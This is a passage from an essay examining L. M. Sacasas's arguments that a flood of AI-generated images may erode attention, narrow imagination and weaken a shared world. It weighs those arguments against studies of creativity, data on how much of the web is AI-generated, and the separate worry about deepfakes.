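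The case of Benjamin Von Wong is less clear. Von Wong, an early user of DALL-E, called it "a wonderful tool for someone like me who cannot draw" in a Wired interview that Postrel quotes. He makes installations and sculptures, and he used the program instead of sketches to try out ideas he might later build. He avoided the friction of drawing, but he would still have to deal with the physical difficulty of building a sculpture that stands up.

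## What does he think a flood of synthetic images does to attention and imagination?

An image generator may suit Von Wong very well and still do harm once millions of people use one. Sacasas's worry about quantity began with text. In *Reading As Counter-Practice*, the instalment of The Convivial Society before "Lonely Surfaces", he wrote that he was nearing the end of a novel for the first time in quite a while and had found it hard to get started. He thinks people skim because there is far too much text to read properly, and he calls skimming "a coping mechanism". But the habit carried over to his other reading, and when he picked up something demanding, his mind wandered after a few moments.

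In "Lonely Surfaces" he suggested people might come to treat pictures the same way. NAB Amplify quotes him describing a gaze that is "content to bounce from point to point searching but never delving". Someone who looks at Bruegel's "Harvesters" like this sees the yellow field but misses the bathers in the pond.

*Measured from the feed* (2026) combines figures from six providers with its own measurements of two others, and estimates that about 6.2 billion AI-generated videos are made each year, more than half of them with Grok Imagine. At five seconds each, a year's output would take nearly a thousand years to watch. But this is a count of videos made, and many of them may have been seen only by the person who typed the prompt.

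It is harder to find out how many generated pictures people see, and none of the figures below gives their share of an ordinary person's feed. *Machines in the Crowd* (2025) cites crowdsourced data that put generated pictures below 0.5% of image posts through late 2023. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) looked at the top 30 search results for various hashtags and found at most three AI-generated posts per hashtag in any one country on Instagram, but significantly more on TikTok. In the 10,722 posts that *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) covers, the share with an AI label rises steadily with the date of upload. Better detection may explain some of that rise, and the researchers found at least some of the posts by searching for AI-related keywords. The figure for text is firmer. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages had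 AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

Even that share wouldn't settle the matter, because people see about as many videos in an hour of scrolling whoever made them. People were already spending that hour on their phones and feeds by 2022, so generators can't be the original reason that they skim. But generators could make the habit worse. A viewer who stops at ten pictures and finds nothing in any of them may learn not to stop at the eleventh, even if it is a Bruegel. Researchers could test this by giving people feeds with different proportions of generated pictures for some weeks and then timing how long they look at a painting. The counts above are far from such a test. The nearest evidence is Wang and colleagues' finding that people who saw a painting for half a second hardly cared whether its label credited a human or an AI. If that's right, a generated picture serves a skimmer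 almost as well as any other.

Critics have long complained about new media's effect on attention. In the same essay, Sacasas retells Illich's account of the 12th century, when chapter headings, indices and new page layouts let readers go straight to the passage they wanted. Scholars have skipped around in books ever since, and some still read deeply. An essay that (Roughly) Daily (2026) quotes finds "a seductive simplicity" in the story that screens are destroying thought, although it reports that average adult literacy improved over the past decade in only two of the countries the OECD surveyed, Denmark and Finland. The history of reading shows that skimming and deep reading can coexist, but not that every balance between them is harmless. Sacasas doesn't claim that the damage is permanent. He kept reading his novel and eventually became absorbed in it, which suggests that he was out of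 practice.

### Teal and orange

Sacasas takes his point about imagination from Annie Dorsen, a theatre artist who works with programmers to write the code that generates each evening's show. Dorsen (2022) tried DALL-E and Midjourney for a new piece and compared them to a slot machine. She couldn't tell what difference it made to use one word rather than another, so the only pleasure was in seeing the result and pulling the lever again. She was struck by how Midjourney's founder, David Holz, described the program's default style: "It likes to use teal and orange."

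Dorsen thought professional artists would soon get bored, but she worried about hobbyists, doodlers and children, who now get a finished picture before they have had to imagine one. She called the result "symbolic misery", a term from the philosopher Bernard Stiegler. According to the publisher's summary of *Symbolic Misery* (Stiegler, 2014), industrial technology has taken over the making of symbols, and "conditioning substitutes for experience". Someone who asks for an epic landscape a hundred times, and gets teal and orange each time, may start to picture epic landscapes in those colours.

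NAB Amplify credits Dorsen, Sacasas and Stiegler with the claim that a person who lives like this "has forgotten how to think". The words are Dorsen's, and she was describing Hannah Arendt's idea of a lonely person. Stiegler was more hopeful, since he thought artists outside the capitalist economy could resist.

Downes, who says he lacks artistic ability, answered Dorsen with "Really?" He thought a generator might free him to show what he could otherwise express only in a few halting words. Many people are in his position, and *Parrots on a Wet, Black Bough* reports that image generators have attracted millions of users since 2022.

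Experiments give each of them some support. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues showed 60 people an example of a chatbot's avatar and asked them to sketch ideas for their own. Some could use an image generator, some could search Google for images, and the rest had no help. People with the generator stuck more closely to the example, and they had fewer, less varied and less original ideas than people without help. This is roughly what Dorsen feared. But everyone in the study could at least sketch, whereas Downes's alternative to a generated picture may be having no picture at all.

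In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) studied more than four million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing site. Artists who started using image generators produced about 25% more works. Their most unusual subjects became more novel, but their subjects became less novel on average, and their visual style became less novel too. The artists chose whether to use AI, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

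An experiment with stories suggests why users might not notice any narrowing. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories, and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers thought the stories with AI ideas were better, especially those by less creative writers, but these stories were also more like one another. A writer could see that their own story had improved, but would have to read the others to notice the similarity.

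The claim that generators make people's output more alike has reasonable support, at least for the tools of 2022 and 2023. These studies measured what people produced, so they did not test Dorsen's larger claim that people who use generators for years lose the ability to form an inner life.

### Why generators keep culture in the past

Sacasas explains the sameness by arguing, in a passage NAB Amplify quotes, that the success of these tools depends on how predictably they "fit existing patterns". He grants that new work has always drawn on the past. Bruegel, too, drew on the harvest scenes that calendar illustrators had been painting for centuries. But developers train an image generator by rewarding it for how well it reconstructs existing pictures, and nobody trained Bruegel that way.

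Sacasas's explanation extends the theses about the internet that he had published that summer. According to NAB Amplify, he argued that everything people do online leaves a record, even which buttons they hover over. People spend their energy arguing about these records, while companies mine them to predict and steer what people do next, which produces more records. Image generators fit this description well, because the pictures people post become training data and the generated pictures go back onto the web, where the next model may learn from them.

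Hintze and colleagues (2025) ran a small version of this loop in *Autonomous Language-Image Generation Loops Converge to Generic Visual Motifs*. One program made a picture from a prompt, a second described it, and the first made a new picture from the description, over and over. However varied the starting prompts were, the pictures drifted towards about a dozen stock scenes, such as lighthouses in storms. Unlike on the real web, though, nobody chose or changed anything along the way.

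Berjon agrees with the theses but gives a different reason for them. He thinks people live in "a reality designed through past simulations of the future", because companies use past behaviour to forecast what people might do, then nudge them towards the outcomes the companies prefer. He compares this to the domestication of animals, which trades convenience for pliability. Berjon blames whoever controls the systems, so his account allows for a remedy. For example, search and social networks could become basic services on which anyone could build their own way of recommending things. Sacasas proposes no such remedy in his seventh thesis, which describes the past as "a black hole sucking the future into itself".

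Berjon's view explains the teal and orange better, since a company chose that default and could choose another. It is less useful for the training method, because a publicly owned generator would still learn by reconstructing old pictures. An artist like Rafman, who keeps the failures, would still have to work against it.

### Eating illusions

By 2026 Sacasas was comparing the experience of a flood of synthetic images to eating a conjured supper in Ursula Le Guin's *The Tombs of Atuan*. The wizard Ged and a young woman, Tenar, are crossing a desert with no food, and Tenar asks whether magic could help. Ged says he could call a rabbit by name, but killing an animal he had called that way would be a breach of trust. He then mentions the supper, an illusion that leaves people hungrier. Mandy Brown, in Working Library's *Hungrier than before*, says that eating the illusion is exactly what it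 is like to read, watch or listen to slop.

The comparison holds even if people enjoy slop, because someone can be absorbed by it and still feel empty an hour later. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how ordinary users understand slop, suggests that viewers may find it instantly enjoyable, and that its bright colours and rapid scene changes can make it difficult to look away from.

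Sacasas also uses the rabbit. He thinks people who want convenience will risk their trust in one another, though he doesn't develop the point. 404 Media's *Your AI Use Is Breaking My Brain* has good examples. Its writer has received obviously AI-generated apologies from people trying to get out of a social engagement, and has sat through wedding speeches partly written by AI.

Brown concedes that "it's not only AI". Marketing teams were already using audience data to produce soulless books, films and music, and she considers a good deal of this content "more or less the same" as slop. Sacasas quotes the concession with approval, but it is a bigger problem for his argument than he acknowledges. Somebody drew the cartoon animal on the cereal box, and a child can wonder about that person just as his daughters could wonder who made the cat in the oak. If the cereal box is an illusion too, then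 a human maker isn't enough to make a picture nourishing, and the lack of one can't be all that is wrong with slop. If the box isn't an illusion, Brown goes too far in likening so much commercial work to slop.

His best answer is to treat it as a matter of degree. An illustrator working to a marketing brief decides less than Bruegel did but more than a generator's user usually does. Myers and Story (2026) make a similar argument in *The Sloppy Hyperreality of Sora*. The French philosopher Jean Baudrillard thought that advertising, television and Disneyland had detached images from reality. Myers and Story point out that people still made those images and ran Disneyland, whereas generative AI removes nearly all of them from the process.

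Brown thinks AI also makes the illusion faster to produce, slicker and far more plentiful, "until you come to believe there is nothing else out there". This last effect would be new, but it depends on whether generated work crowds out other work, which can't be determined by counting videos. Myers and Story think obvious fakery might instead drive some people back to life away from screens, though they note that the usual advice, "touch grass", is itself a meme.

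The claim about hunger is also untested. Kommers and Holtzman (2026), in *AI as Entertainment*, argue that the field of AI is unprepared to measure how large amounts of entertaining generated content will affect society. A first step would be to have people watch an hour of generated clips and an hour of similar clips made by humans, without telling them which was which, and ask how they felt after each. If they felt equally hollow after both, the cause would be the feed rather than AI generation.

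### Arendt's table

Sacasas's concern for the shared world comes from Arendt's *The Human Condition*, which compares the world to a table that brings people together and also keeps them apart. In The Convivial Society's *Common Worlds, Common Sense, and the Digital Realm*, he draws two requirements from her. Shared things must outlast any one life, and different people must be able to see the same things, because that is how each of them knows those things are real. Arendt imagined a séance at which the table suddenly vanishes, leaving nothing between the sitters. Sacasas thinks life online is a little like this, and in that essay he blames digital media in general.

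In "Feeding on Illusions" he adds that only a person can help maintain such a world. The music video he saw on New Year's Eve fails both of Arendt's requirements. Once he had lost track of it, he couldn't show it to anyone, whereas his daughters all saw the same cat in the same tree. The Sora app, which OpenAI launched in autumn 2025 for sharing generated videos, didn't last either. *Measured from the feed* recorded 3.3 million public videos there in 54 days, and OpenAI discontinued the app shortly afterwards.

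But generated pictures can bring people together. Tung Tung Sahur, for example, became well known enough to be worth a legal fight. Sacasas could reply that it became common property only because people kept passing it on and adding to it. That seems right, but then a generated picture can at least be material for a shared world. He also offers no evidence that people who watch a lot of slop make fewer things for one another, which his argument needs.

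### How this differs from the worry about deepfakes

Most public anxiety about synthetic media concerns deception. The Blog of the APA's *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (2025) uses "deepfake" loosely, for any realistic video, audio or image generated by machine learning, and argues that using one honestly is surprisingly hard. Fallis gives the usual reason for concern in *Seeing is not believing*. Nobody can be everywhere, so people need recordings they can trust without much checking. Sacasas has written little, if anything, about deepfakes.

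In *Friction Is A Civic Virtue*, Berkowitz describes a video that shows the difference between Fallis's worry and Sacasas's. It appeared to be a 1967 lecture by Arendt, and influential public intellectuals shared it, but it came from an account that makes fictional AI-generated videos. A clear label would have addressed Fallis's worry but not Sacasas's, because a viewer who knew the truth would still be watching a lecture that nobody gave. Brown does call slop "a deception", but she means that people wrongly think it has nourished them.

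*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tracked the notes that X's users attach to misleading posts and found that authentic pictures with false captions still outnumber AI-generated ones, though the AI-generated ones are rising, especially in video. Carrigan (2024), in *The perceived truth-value of deep fakes is less important than the fact*, quotes the critic Rob Horning, who objects to treating AI images as a special kind of fakery because doing so makes ordinary staged politics look genuine. Brown's concession about commercial content guards against a similar mistake.

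The two worries combine when people begin to suspect everything. When the writer at 404 Media asked friends and family for examples of AI spam from their Facebook feeds, a few sent art and photographs that people had made. The article also cites a Pew poll in which most people doubted that they could tell the difference. In *Weekly Grounding #146*, Kelley quotes a profile of Hany Farid, who detects fakes for a living but had begun to fail his own tests and said, "I don't trust anything."

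A few friends' mistakes can't show how often people take real pictures for AI-generated ones. If the mistake is common, it matters a great deal to Sacasas. In Wang and colleagues' second experiment, people who took their time over a painting liked it less when its label credited AI. Suspecting that a picture is AI-generated may well have the same effect as the label. A viewer who suspects that a program put the bathers in Bruegel's pond has no reason to wonder why they are there.
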